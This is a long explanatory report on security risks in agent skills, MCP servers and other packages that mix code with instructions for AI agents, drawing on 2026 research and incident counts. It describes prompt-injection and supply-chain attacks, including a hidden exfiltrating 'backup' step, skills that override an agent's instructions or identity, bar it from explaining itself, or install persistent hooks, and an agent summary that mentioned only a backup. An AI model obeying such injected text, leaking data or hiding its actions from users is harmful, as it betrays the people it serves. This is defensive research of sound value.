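# Security risks of software that is both code and instructions to AI tools

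## How an AI tool reads and runs a package of code and instructions

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands and use the network for a user. People extend agents much as they extend other software, by installing packages that strangers have written. Many of these packages now contain both code for a computer to execute and ordinary prose for the model to read and act on. A file or package that contains both is a hybrid artifact. Its code channel is the part that takes effect when a machine executes it, and its instruction channel is the part that takes effect when a model reads it and acts on it.

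A model produces each output from its context, which is all the text available to it at that point: the vendor's standing instructions, the user's request, the files the agent has opened, and the results of earlier commands. All of this arrives as one run of text. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text where the agent will read it, and the model treats that text as an instruction even though its source is untrusted. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this with database software, where a programmer can send a query and its values through separate channels so that the database never takes a value for part of the query. The packages it studies have no such second channel.

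A registry is a public catalogue from which people install packages, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Registries make possible supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they install from someone else. An attacker can do this without breaking into anyone's computer, by publishing a package that looks useful or taking over one that people already trust, then waiting for people to install it.

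### Four hybrid artifacts

A skill is a folder that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. It contains an instruction file, named SKILL.md, and can also include scripts and resources. A company might write one for expense reports, with a page of instructions for filling in the form and a short program that checks the totals. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic released it as an open standard that December, and several dozen agent products have since adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex.

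A project configuration file sits in a code repository and gives an agent standing instructions or settings. For example, a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md might contain an instruction to run tests before each change is added, while a settings file beside it starts a formatting program whenever a session opens. The formatting command is a hook, which is a command that the agent program runs automatically at a set event. Hooks interest attackers because they run without any decision by the model, whereas written instructions work only if the model follows them. The written instructions are still hard to avoid, since agents load AGENTS.md in full with every message, according to *@skills* (2026).

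An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface introduced in November 2024. A calendar server might offer one tool that lists appointments and another that creates them, each with a few sentences of description. The model reads the descriptions to choose a tool and the values to pass to it. The server's code then carries out the call, sometimes on the user's computer and with the user's access. Li and colleagues credit the protocol with partly separating data from instructions, because each tool takes defined parameters, but the model still reads the descriptions as prose.

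The fourth artifact, an ordinary software package with a README file, predates agents. For example, a developer asks an agent to add a charting library to a website. The agent installs the package from npm and reads its README to learn how to use it. The README was written for human programmers, who would look at a strange command before typing it. When an agent reads it and can run the commands it contains, the documentation becomes an instruction channel without any change to the package.

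These artifacts also depend on one another and on outside software, so a user who installs one folder may be relying on a good deal that is not in it. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 1.43 million skills and found that 8.92% depended on other skills, 15.48% on software packages, and 22.25% on outside services such as MCP servers. The skill format has no standard place to declare such dependencies, so the evidence for them is scattered through metadata, prose and scripts.

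### How an agent loads a skill

Agent Skills' *Specification*, the public definition of the format, requires a skill's folder to contain SKILL.md, which must open with two fields: a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. The instructions follow in any form. Scripts, reference documents and templates are optional. The name and description are part of the skill's metadata, the fields that registries, users and agents use to find and choose an artifact.

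An agent's context holds a limited number of tokens, the words and word fragments into which a model divides text. The format therefore has the agent load the folder in three stages instead of reading it all at once.

When a session starts, the agent program copies the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing text that comes before the user's first message. According to Anthropic's *Agent Skills* documentation, each skill adds about 100 tokens, so a user can keep many installed. The documentation's example is a skill named pdf-processing, whose description mentions extracting text, filling in forms and merging documents. At this point, the model has only the skill's name and description.

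The agent loads a skill's instructions when a request matches the skill's description. For example, if a user asks for the text of a PDF and a summary, and the model judges that the description fits, the agent opens SKILL.md with an ordinary file-reading command. Li and colleagues write this choice as a function r(q, m), which equals 1 if the skill's metadata m is relevant to the request q and 0 if it is not. The notation looks more exact than the choice it represents, because no program computes r by a fixed rule. The model decides by reading a description that the skill's own author wrote. Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026), in *GitSkills*, call the selection probabilistic and point out that no compiler or type checker verifies it, as one would verify a call between pieces of ordinary code.

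The agent uses the remaining files last, and only when the text calls for them. In the PDF example, SKILL.md refers to a separate guide on forms, but the agent does not open it because the user did not want a form filled in. If the agent did open the guide, its text would enter the context, just as the text of SKILL.md did.

When the agent issues a command to run a script, the computer executes it outside the model's context and returns only the output, such as "Validation passed" or an error message. Anthropic presents this as efficient, since even a long script's code uses no tokens, however often the agent runs it. But the model therefore normally acts on the output of a script it has never seen. A script that prints "Validation passed" may have done other things first. An agent with access to the folder could read the script before running it, but the format does not require it to.

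How much a script can do depends on where it runs, so a folder that is harmless in one product can be dangerous in another. Skills that developers use through Anthropic's programming interface run in a closed container with no network access. In Claude Code, a coding agent that works on the user's own machine, skills have the same network access as any other program there. On the claude.ai website, their access depends on the settings that users and administrators choose.

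### Text and code as a pair

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing scanners, represents a skill as a pair, S = (M, C), where M is the SKILL.md document and C = {c₁, …, cₙ} is the set of scripts. An attacker can put harmful code into C or harmful instructions into M. In what the paper calls a mixed attack, the attacker splits the chain of actions between M and C, so the harm appears only when the agent both follows the text and runs the code.

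M and C correspond only roughly to the instruction channel and the code channel. A SKILL.md file can contain blocks of code, and Guo and colleagues count a malicious block there as an attack by code even though it is in M. A script in C can also give the model new instructions that appear nowhere in M, because whatever the script prints comes back into the context as text.

In *From Instructions to Exploits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a small example of a combined attack to explain why they built a scanner that analyses text and code together. The example is a skill that helps an agent create and edit PowerPoint presentations. Most of its text is plain guidance on working with or without a template. When the agent edits an existing presentation, step five packs the edited slides into a finished file, and step six requires the agent to run a "backup" script on that file. The short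 script opens the file and sends its contents to a fixed address on an outside server.

Someone who reads only the text sees a workflow that ends with a backup, which is a normal place for one. The step mentions no server or private data. A suspicious reader might wonder why the backup is mandatory, but that is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

Someone who reads only the script finds a program that uploads whatever file it receives. Real backup tools do this, and so do skills that publish or share documents. Zhao and colleagues warn that a rule against every script that sends data out would also flag legitimate skills. A reader cannot tell from the code which file the script will get, whether its contents are confidential, or whether the user asked for an upload. The unfamiliar address is still a real clue, and a careful reviewer might well stop there. Judged by its code alone, the script is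 better described as unexplained than as innocent.

The instructions and the script together show what happens to the file. The user asks for a change to one slide. The agent edits the slide, packs the file and, following step six of the instructions, passes it to the script, which sends it to a server the user never mentioned. Whether the skill is malicious still depends on who runs the server, and neither the instructions nor the script contains that information. If the user's employer ran the server, the same instructions and script would be a reasonable backup skill.

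Zhao and colleagues say they found the skill while analysing real-world skills, but it began as a research demonstration. Their reference leads to the code repository for *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (2025), in which Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko added the backup line and the script to the PowerPoint skill that Anthropic publishes. The example is good evidence that the design permits the attack, but it doesn't show that criminals have used it.

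Schmotz and colleagues asked Claude Code to change a slide, and when it requested permission to run Python commands, they chose "don't ask again". The upload then ran without another request, and the agent's closing summary mentioned only a backup. The same script failed on Claude's website because the product blocked most outgoing traffic. The researchers then got the model to put a password from the last slide into a link in its answer, which would leak the password if the user opened it. *Skill-Inject* (2026), a later set of test attacks on agents, includes a version of the same backup step.

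### How many skills there are

Users find skills through public registries, also called hubs or marketplaces. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) lists ClawHub, SkillsMP and skills.sh as examples. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites two automated surveys of a single marketplace, which found 15,082 listings in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later.

There is no agreed total for the number of agent skills. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) counts 138,133 unique skills from GitHub (the main public host for code) and one registry. Other counts from the same year range from under 60,000 to nearly 4 million.

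| Source | Date of count or paper | Unit | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *@skills* | July 2026 | Skill folders in repositories that skills.sh indexes | 56,804 |
| Zhao and colleagues | October 2026 | Latest public skill versions on ClawHub | at least 67,453 |
| *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* | August 2026 | Files left after removal of exact duplicates | 138,133 |
| Zhao and colleagues | October 2026 | Skills that skills.sh lists | over 963,000 |
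| Jia and colleagues | July 2026 | Publicly available skills | 1.43 million |
| Guo and colleagues | June 2026 | Skills on SkillsMP | over 1.6 million |
| Destefanis and colleagues | July 2026 | Distinct SKILL.md files on public GitHub | 1,877,981 |
| Zhao and colleagues | October 2026 | SKILL.md files that SkillsMP reports | over 2.27 million |
| Destefanis and colleagues | July 2026 | All SKILL.md files on public GitHub | 3,797,117 |

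Copying accounts for much of the spread. Developers often copy skill folders between repositories, and Destefanis and colleagues found that 50.5% of their files were byte-for-byte copies of another file in the collection. Their lower figure removes only exact copies, so a skill that differs by one comma still counts as new. Counting by name is no better, since Jia and colleagues found that 58.73% of skills share a name with another skill.

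The method of collection affects the count about as much. GitHub's search estimated about 349,000 matches for the file name. Destefanis and colleagues split the search into small ranges of file size, retrieved everything in each range, and found more than ten times as many. They still call the result a lower bound because it leaves out private repositories and many copied ones. The two figures for skills.sh differ by a factor of about seventeen, which a few months of growth seems unlikely to explain. Zhao and colleagues suspect that platforms collect and aggregate skills in different ways.

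This problem also affects any estimate of the share of skills that are malicious. A rate measured on ClawHub, where authors upload their work, does not apply to the millions of files on GitHub, half of which are copies. The number of files also does not measure how many people run them.

### Three views of the danger

Security researchers and vendors can accept all of this and still disagree about what is wrong. One view is that a malicious skill is ordinary malware in a new format, so the defences that software registries have developed should largely work against it. Another is that combining code and instructions creates a new kind of attack, because the harm can lie in how the two work together, which inspecting either part alone will miss. A third is that the problem lies in the authority that users and products give agents, since an agent that can read private files and reach the network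 is exposed to hostile text from any source, including skills.

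## The case that this is ordinary malware in a new package

Attackers hid malware in software packages long before anyone wrote packages for agents. If malicious skills are ordinary malware, attackers should have needed to change little, and much of the evidence fits that. They still want passwords and cryptocurrency, they use familiar tricks to get people to install things, and in at least one case they reused existing code almost line for line.

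### How attackers compromise ordinary packages

In an attack through code alone, the attacker gets a program onto the victim's computer and then something runs it, without any model having to read anything.

The easiest way to manage the first step is typosquatting, in which an attacker publishes a package whose name closely resembles a popular one and waits for someone to install it by mistake. A more ambitious attacker steals the account of a maintainer, a person with the right to publish new versions of an existing package, and uses it to release a poisoned update. That update reaches people who chose the package carefully and may have used it for years. In November 2026, Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) listed a credential stealer in two releases of Microsoft's official agent-framework package for Python. A credential stealer searches a computer for passwords and access keys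 and sends them to the attacker. Checking the package's name would not have helped, because the malware was in the real package.

The second step is often easy because installers run some code themselves. A package can include a script that runs during installation, usually for a legitimate task such as compiling a component for the user's machine. Malware in that script runs before the user has opened anything. Other malware is in the package's main code and runs when a program imports it.

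A Python package named pyconau-funtimes, which Guo and colleagues describe, is a standard example. Its author put the malicious code in setup.py, a file that can run during installation. Regardless of how the package's description is worded, the code connects to the attacker's server and opens a reverse shell, which is a command line on the victim's machine that the attacker controls remotely. The attacker can then read files, copy keys and install more programs with the victim's account access.

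### The same code in a skill

Guo and colleagues compare that package with a skill named math-calculator. Its stated purpose is arithmetic, but its script, calculate.py, contains functionally the same reverse shell with a different server address. The main difference is that the package's code runs during installation, while the skill's runs when a user asks for a calculation and the agent starts the script.

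They also found routines for stealing data, collecting credentials and surviving a restart that closely match code in a collection of 3,026 malicious Python packages. They don't report how many matches they found. The pair therefore shows that attackers can move code from a package to a skill almost unchanged, but not how often they do.

Attackers also reach victims in the same ways as before. *package security problems for ai agents* (2026) points out that people get skills, plugins and MCP servers from npm, PyPI and similar marketplaces, so stolen maintainer accounts and malicious uploads threaten them directly. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign in which attackers copied existing skills on skills.sh and published the copies under lookalike names. The copies were harmless until the attackers added code that stole credentials,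 so the campaign combined typosquatting with a poisoned update.

Attackers may also have moved to skills so quickly simply because the new registries lacked protections that the old ones had taken years to build. According to SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain*, npm did not require a second login factor for its top packages until 2022, and verifiable records of where a package was built became generally available only in October 2023. In February 2026, publishing on ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw assistant, took only a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account, according to Snyk (2026), a company that sells tools for scanning skills. If Snyk's description is right, a wave of malware was likely whether or not models are easy to manipulate.

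### What 703 malicious skills contained

The best support for this view comes from the largest collection of real attacks described in detail. Guo and colleagues gathered 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and its mirrors, including some that the registry had removed and they recovered from old versions in code repositories. Two researchers read each skill's code and text before it entered the collection.

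Of the 703 skills, 607 (86.3%) used a fake prerequisite. One of these, google-workspace, is presented as a tool for working with Google's office programs. A prerequisites section near the top of its instructions requires a helper program called openclaw-agent and links to it. A user or agent that follows the instruction downloads an archive, opens it with the supplied password and runs the malware inside. Snyk explains that attackers use the password to stop antivirus software from inspecting the archive.

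The researchers classed the skills by their main behaviour: 609 (86.6%) delivered malware, 33 stole credentials, 18 stole data and 15 tried to gain higher privileges. Twelve skills attacked the agent's own goals, identity or standing instructions, a kind of attack that has no equivalent in ordinary packages.

A fake prerequisite is hard to classify because it combines a written instruction that gets a program onto the computer with a program that does the damage. Guo and colleagues compare it to a phishing email that tells an employee to install an urgent security update, and they use google-workspace to illustrate prompt injection. Yet they also write that prompt injection is nearly absent from their 703 skills, most of which use fake prerequisites. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the label depends on which half of the attack one considers.

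People who consider this ordinary malware think the program matters more than the instructions. A person could fall for the same instructions in a README, and they lead to a conventional malicious file that a scanner can look for. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, caught 87.9% of the 703. Guo and colleagues conclude that most of the sample is familiar supply-chain abuse adapted to skills. They add that a skill can do more once an agent has selected it, because it can influence the agent's plan and request further installations.

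The percentages describe a few prolific attackers better than attackers in general. Two accounts published 569 of the 703 skills, or 81%. About a third of the skills belong to a campaign to steal cryptocurrency, and one account produced most of those. The search method probably increased this concentration, because the researchers started from skills that security firms had already exposed, then looked for others by the same accounts and on similar topics. This works well for recovering a known campaign but would tend to miss a lone attacker whose skill nobody had reported.

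### Data thieves and agent hijackers

A broader search avoids part of this problem. For *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from skills.rest and SkillsMP, two registries that index public GitHub repositories. They searched the text and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran these in isolated containers with fake credentials as bait, and 762 showed suspicious behaviour. Two researchers independently reviewed those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection.

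One actor was again responsible for most of the confirmed cases, with 85 skills, or 54.1%. Each skill impersonated a different brand. The attacker changed the visible parts to suit the brand but left 26 lines identical in every skill, including a promise that the user's credentials would never leave the computer. The skills also downloaded and ran a program from the attacker's server. Liu and colleagues argue that a registry could remove a campaign like this with little effort by comparing new uploads with known templates. One would expect to fight mass-produced malware the same way.

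They divide the attackers by technique into 110 data thieves and 16 agent hijackers. Data thieves download and run outside code, usually to collect credentials, and do not try to override the agent's instructions. Agent hijackers override those instructions without downloading outside code. One example is an email skill that tells the agent to copy every message to the attacker's address without asking or telling the user.

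Only eight skills use both techniques, far fewer than chance would predict. Liu and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.11, where 1 would mean the two techniques occur independently. They attribute this to different aims, theft in one case and control in the other. The email skill doesn't fit this explanation well, because an attacker who receives copies of someone's messages is stealing data.

A more practical explanation is that each technique makes the other unnecessary. An attacker whose program is already running on the computer can steal from it without changing how the model interprets its task, and one who can get the agent to send the emails doesn't need a program. Using both would take more work and give a reviewer more to notice.

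The single large actor also accounts for much of the pattern. At least 83 of its 85 skills download and run outside code. Only eight skills in the whole dataset both do that and try to override instructions, so at least 75 of the 110 data thieves must be this actor's work. That leaves at most 35 other data thieves and the 16 hijackers, a small basis for claiming that attackers in general have split into two groups.

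SKILL.md is a new kind of file, but most of the harmful patterns that Liu and colleagues found in it would be familiar to someone who reviews packages. They counted 632 vulnerabilities, meaning separate instances of these patterns, and located 84.2% of them in SKILL.md files, which they present as an attack surface that packages do not have. But SKILL.md can also contain commands, so the location of a pattern does not determine its kind. Only 209 of the 632 instances fall into the four categories that concern instructions to the model. Even if all 209 were in SKILL.md, more than 300 others in those files would be things like downloading a remote script or collecting credentials.

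The figure of 157 could be too high or too low. It probably includes at least one skill that no criminal made, since one case closely matches the PowerPoint demonstration by Schmotz and colleagues. It may also leave out malicious skills, because a skill that waits longer than the 60 seconds allowed for each test would escape detection. The researchers checked a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates and found dormant triggers in 93.2% of that sample, though a dormant trigger is not necessarily malicious.

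The test is also better at catching attacks that look like malware. A skill reached human review if it leaked the bait credentials, contacted an unexplained server, unpacked hidden code or tried to gain higher privileges. An instruction that made an agent give slanted advice would do none of these. The count of 16 skills that hijack agents is therefore a less reliable guide to how common hijacking is than the count of 110 skills that steal is to how common theft is.

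### Why the ClawHub counts differ

Liu and colleagues searched two registries, but not ClawHub, where the best-known campaign took place. Published figures for it range from 76 to 1,184 malicious skills within about two months, and the figure in one headline is 1,467. Much of the difference arises because the firms counted different things.

Koi Security, a security company, audited the registry in late January 2026 and judged 341 of its 2,857 skills malicious. Intelligibberish's *341 Malicious Skills Found on ClawHub* (2026), a blog report from 5 February, attributes 335 of those to one coordinated campaign. The same blog's later summary, *OpenClaw's Supply Chain Collapse* (2026), reports that the count rose to 824 within three weeks and to 1,184 in March, when Antiy CERT, another security firm's response team, published its total.

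| Who counted | Date in 2026 | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | Late January | 341 of 2,857 | Skills that its audit judged malicious |
| Snyk | 5 February | 1,467 of 3,984 | Skills with any security flaw, including accidents |
| Snyk | 5 February | 534 of 3,984 | Skills with at least one critical problem |
| Snyk | 5 February | 76 | Malicious skills that human reviewers confirmed |
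| Later total that Intelligibberish gives | Within three weeks of Koi's audit | 824 | Malicious skills, as the registry passed 10,700 |
| Antiy CERT | March | 1,184 | Malicious skills that attackers had uploaded |

Snyk's three numbers come from one scan and differ widely because each counts a different category. The headline of its announcement describes 1,467 "malicious payloads", but the body gives that as the number of skills with any flaw, such as an access key that a careless author left in a file. People confirmed 76 as malicious, so the headline overstates the count by a factor of about nineteen.

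Differences in method may explain why Snyk confirmed only 76 malicious skills about a week after Koi had found 341. A confirmed count depends on how many suspicious skills people have time to inspect, and Snyk describes reviewing only hundreds. Its *Technical Report* (2026) adds that the scan used a historical copy of ClawHub and counted each combination of author and skill once, regardless of version. The same malware under a new name still counted separately. Koi may also have used a looser standard, since a firm that recognises one template can attribute hundreds of skills to it without examining each as closely.

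Antiy's count of 1,184 malicious skills is cumulative. Guo and colleagues cite it as the number that attackers uploaded during the campaign, so it can include skills that ClawHub had already taken down. It therefore doesn't measure the share of the registry that was dangerous on a given day. The blog Intelligibberish equates it with about one skill in five, but 1,184 would be about 11% of the blog's own figure of more than 10,700 skills, and less if the registry had kept growing.

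The gap between suspected and confirmed malware also appears outside ClawHub. According to Live in the Future's *ai skill supply chain 169x security deficit*, the security company ESET scanned nearly 900,000 skills from March 2026 onwards, classed about 25,000 as suspicious, and blocked just over 3,000 as malicious. The count of suspicious skills is more alarming, but 3,000 malicious skills is still a large number.

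### Have attackers moved from code to instructions?

All of these collections began in the first half of 2026, and attackers may since have changed their methods. A report by Ox Security, another security vendor, which analysed 542,207 software components between July and October 2026, seems to show that they have. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 26% of flagged skills, and code that runs at installation or import in 0%. Tool poisoning means placing harmful instructions in a tool description that a model reads. If attackers no longer need code, the theory that this is ordinary malware applies only to earlier attacks.

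The 0% for skills would be expected even if every flagged skill contained a malicious program, because a skill's scripts normally run during a task, not at installation or import. The math-calculator skill opens a full reverse shell on the victim's machine but would not count towards this figure. Ox's category suits packages, whose installers do run code. It partly suits MCP servers, which people often install as packages, and Ox found execution at installation or import in 16% of flagged servers.

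The 26% figure depends on which skills Ox flagged and what it counted as prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine describes the components as suspicious but doesn't report how many skills Ox flagged or what test it used. If the test was broad, the flagged skills could include many that were clumsy or merely unusual, as Snyk's 1,467 did. Ox also found instructions to send data out in 44% of flagged skills. Some of those must be attacks, but a skill that posts reports to a company's chat channel also contains such an instruction.

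Security firms also use the term prompt injection inconsistently. Snyk found malicious code in all 76 of its confirmed malicious skills and prompt injection in 91% of them, which it interprets as a new convergence of two methods. But in one example of its scanner's output, the scanner reported prompt injection because a prerequisite contained a disguised command to download and run a program. Guo and colleagues would generally count the same trick as malware delivery. The share of prompt injection among the same attacks on the same registry can therefore be close to zero or close to 90%, depending on the definition. Ox's figure is 26%, and without its definition there is no way to tell which of the two counts it resembles.

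If the figure is accurate, 74% of flagged skills still had neither prompt injection nor tool poisoning. The article does not explain what was wrong with them. They may contain malicious scripts that run during a task. Most definitions would class these as ordinary malware, and neither percentage would include them.

Conventional malware still appears in the reports. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) covers research that the security company Acronis published in November. The skills posed as useful tools and delivered trojans (harmful programs disguised as legitimate ones), cryptocurrency miners and information stealers. The article does not give upload dates, so some of the skills could belong to the campaign from early in the year.

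A real shift towards instructions is plausible, because registries now look for fake prerequisites and attackers whose uploads keep being removed have a reason to try something else. But Ox's sample, test for flagging and categories all differ from those of Guo and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues, and any of these differences could produce the contrast. Showing a change would require examining one registry at two dates with the same definitions. In the attacks that researchers have described in enough detail to classify, most of the harm still comes from a program that a person or an agent has run.

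## The case that code and instructions together make a new kind of attack

Even if most malicious skills so far have delivered familiar malware, hybrid artifacts may allow something new, because the harm can lie in how text and code work together. In the PowerPoint skill with the mandatory "backup", the text specified which file to send and the script specified where to send it.

Zhao and colleagues make this more exact by translating written instructions into the same form as code. An instruction to read a file becomes v₀ = read_file(path), and an instruction to upload it becomes http_post(address, v₀). Because v₀ appears in both lines, an analyst can follow the file's contents from the disk to the outside server. In a skill, one of those lines may come from SKILL.md and the other from a script, and neither alone shows the whole path.

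Guo and colleagues also include the advertised task in the comparison. A skill that deploys a website may need to read an access key, but a skill that does arithmetic does not, even if both contain the same line of code for it. An attacker can use the skill's text to justify the code, presenting reading credentials as setting up a login and running a strange program as starting a helper. *SkillMutator* (Kim, Song and Shin, 2026) gives the example of a spreadsheet skill whose text describes an attacker's leftover files as a way to make the program start faster.

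Skills differ from ordinary software in that prose connects their parts. The behavior of ordinary software also depends on how its parts combine. A program can read an address from a settings file, and attackers have long split malware into a small downloader and a harmful program that arrives later. But the rules of a programming language determine what a line of code does, while whether an agent carries out step six of a SKILL.md file depends on the model, the user's request and whatever else is in the context. An analyst can trace what would happen if the agent followed the instructions, but can't establish from the files alone that it will.

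The stronger version of the argument is that the code and the instructions can each be innocent on their own. Guo and colleagues make a weaker claim, because their definition requires only that neither half looks fully malicious. The PowerPoint skill supports only the weaker version, since the unexplained address in its script is already a reason for doubt.

### Counting the kinds of attack

To find out which attacks are possible, Guo and colleagues drew up a taxonomy and tried to build a working example of every kind. They describe each attack by its vector (code, instructions or both), the harmful behaviour it is meant to cause, and how the attacker inserts it into an otherwise normal skill.

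Nine of the fifteen behaviours affect the computer: stealing data, stealing credentials, running remote code, installing malware, surviving a restart, opening a reverse shell, encrypting files for ransom, using up the machine's resources, and gaining higher privileges. The other six affect the agent. An attacker can give it a new identity, get it to ignore safety rules, override its earlier instructions, extract its system prompt, redirect its task, or put false or biased material into its answers.

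How an attack is inserted depends on whether it uses code, instructions or both. Malicious code can go into a new script, a new function in an existing script, the middle of an existing function, or a code block in SKILL.md. Malicious instructions can shape the whole document, take up one to three sentences of a harmless one, or be placed where a human reader is unlikely to see them. In a combined attack, the agent follows instructions to download a file, write a settings file or fetch content into memory, and a script then uses the result.

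| Vector | Behaviours | Ways to insert the attack | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 9 | 4 | 36 |
| Instructions | 15 | 3 | 45 |
| Code and instructions combined | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| Total | | | 108 |

The total, 9×4 + 15×3 + 9×3 = 108, is a plan for coverage, not a count of the kinds of attack seen in use. A finer or coarser list would give a different number. For example, one more way of hiding instructions would add fifteen combinations.

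The taxonomy also partly supports the view that the danger is familiar. Guo and colleagues took the nine computer behaviours from earlier work on malicious packages and the six agent behaviours from studies of prompt injection. The 27 combined entries lead to the same nine outcomes as the code entries. On this view, a combined attack is a new way to cause a known kind of harm, and its importance depends on whether it works and whether defenders can see it.

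### A combined attack step by step

A skill that sends a team's weekly report to a shared folder could also contain a settings-file attack. A user installs the skill and later asks for the report. The agent sees that the request matches the skill's description and reads SKILL.md.

The text tells the agent to prepare a settings file before sending anything. It may provide the values or say where to get them. This looks like the ordinary setup that many programs require, and the file does nothing by itself.

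Next, the text instructs the agent to run the skill's script. The script loads the settings and acts on them, as an ordinary publishing tool would. Its code doesn't need to contain the attacker's address or the name of the private folder the attacker wants, because both can come from the file the agent has just written. With those values, the script sends the private folder out along with the report. It then prints that the upload succeeded. The agent normally sees only that output, so it tells the user that the report is ready.

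Splitting an attack between instructions and code makes it depend on the agent at two points. If the agent skips the setup, the script has no harmful settings to load, and if the agent refuses to run the script, the settings file goes unused. Ordinary malware does not depend on an agent in this way, so combined attacks might fail much more often than attacks through code alone.

### How often the generated attacks worked

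Guo and colleagues tested this on 3,757 skills that they generated with a language model modified to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. For each one, they gave the model a harmless skill to use as a disguise, examples of real attacks, and one of the 108 combinations to produce.

They then installed each skill in a closed container with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and sent the agent a request that matched the skill's advertised purpose. Monitoring software recorded the files, processes and network connections involved. A second model judged whether the expected behaviour had occurred. This mattered most for attacks through instructions, which may leave nothing in the system's records. Two researchers later checked 300 of the successful skills by hand and agreed with every label.

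Attacks through code succeeded in 94.5% of cases, combined attacks in 91.9%, and attacks through instructions in 75.8%. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to how each attack takes effect. Once a script starts, the computer executes it even if a model would reject its purpose. Instructions work only if the model follows them, which depends on their wording and context.

The success rate depended heavily on where the attacker put the instructions. When the whole document supported the attack, 89.7% of attacks succeeded. The rate fell to 74.3% when a few harmful sentences were mixed into harmless text, and to 62.5% when the instructions were hidden where people were less likely to notice them, such as in comments or invisible characters.

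Much of the gap in success rates between vectors comes from differences in the attackers' goals. Only the instruction group includes the six attacks on the agent itself, which succeeded 72.0% of the time. For the nine computer behaviours that all three groups share, instructions succeeded 88.2% of the time, less than four percentage points below the combined attacks.

The combined attacks were weak mainly at gaining higher privileges, where they succeeded 74.2% of the time, against 95.9% for the code attacks. This behaviour requires the agent's preparation to match the paths and permissions that the script expects. Across the other behaviours, the combined attacks succeeded in 95.2% of cases and the code attacks in 94.3%. The need for the model's cooperation therefore hindered the attacker very little.

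These percentages don't measure a real attack's chance of success. When a skill failed, the generator got up to three more attempts, so the results are closer to what a persistent attacker can build than to how often a first draft works. The test request also matched the skill, and no user was there to question an odd step.

The instruction figures need a further correction because a skill passed if the agent either did what the attacker wanted or recognised the malicious instruction and refused it. That rule makes sense for a collection meant to test scanners, since a skill is malicious even if an agent refuses to obey it. As a measure of successful attacks, however, 75.8% is too high because it includes refusals, which Guo and colleagues do not report separately. The real difference between code and instructions is therefore probably larger than the published one.

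### Attacks on the agent itself

Of the 703 skills that Guo and colleagues collected in the wild, 12 attack the agent itself. Five of these redirect the agent's goal, three override its instructions, two replace its identity, one bypasses safety rules and one manipulates its output.

One example, a skill named project-init, persists after the task the user loaded it for. Its setup script adds a hook to Claude Code's settings file. The hook downloads and runs the attacker's code at the start of every new session, even if the user never uses the skill again.

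Two others, moltbookagent and publish-dist, try to change the agent's purpose. Their instructions describe the agent as an autonomous, sovereign being that expands and evolves. A helper script looks for the sentence in the agent's prompt that states its purpose and replaces it with a commitment to serve a named person and advance that person's project. The new text also tells the agent to collect the system prompts of other agents and spread the project to them.

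The skill autonomous-mobile-builder is written to take priority over other instructions. Its file opens with a supposed system override that limits the agent to one fixed reply, bars it from explaining what it is doing, and allows it to act only by running the commands in the file. Users would therefore have no explanations from the agent to help them notice trouble.

Guo and colleagues hold that such attacks have no equivalent in ordinary packages. This is convincing for identity and instruction priority, but less so for the session hook. Malware has long added commands to files that run when a user logs in or opens a terminal. The session hook does the same in a newer file and, like any hook, belongs to the code channel.

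It is also hard to tell how much the more original attacks accomplish. Guo and colleagues describe the text and scripts of the two identity skills but do not report that any agent adopted the new purpose. In their generated tests, overriding instructions had the lowest success rate of all fifteen behaviours, at 63.3%, and that figure includes refusals. A script that rewrites a prompt also has to find the prompt somewhere it can edit.

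These skills expose a gap in the taxonomy, which covers attacks on the agent only when they are made through text. In project-init, a script installs the hook, and in the two identity skills, a script edits the prompt while the written instructions steer the agent the same way. The identity skills look like combined attacks on the agent, which none of the taxonomy's 108 combinations covers. If attackers develop this method further, a test built from the taxonomy could miss it.

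### Malware that prompts an agent

In a skill, text usually gets the agent to run code. Several attacks since July 2025 used the opposite order, with malicious code running first and sending written instructions to an AI tool the victim had already installed.

The earliest of these involved Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that programmers add to the Visual Studio Code editor. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the system that built the extension had a GitHub access token with more permissions than necessary. An attacker obtained the token and used it to add malicious code to the project's public repository. The release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

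The code was supposed to run when the extension started and call Amazon Q's command-line agent, according to *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry published by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. A syntax error prevented the call. AWS distributed the malicious code to users but found that it had not changed any customer's systems. The incident is good evidence that an attacker could get such code into an official product, but because the agent was never called, it doesn't show what the agent would have done with the instructions.

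A month later, a similar attack did run on victims' machines. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of several npm packages from Nx, a widely used tool for building JavaScript projects. According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the project's own account, an attacker proposed a change to the code and wrote shell commands into the proposal's title. An automated check treated the title as commands and ran them, which eventually gave the attackers the token for publishing packages. No model took part in this step, so the confusion of text with instructions is older than AI agents.

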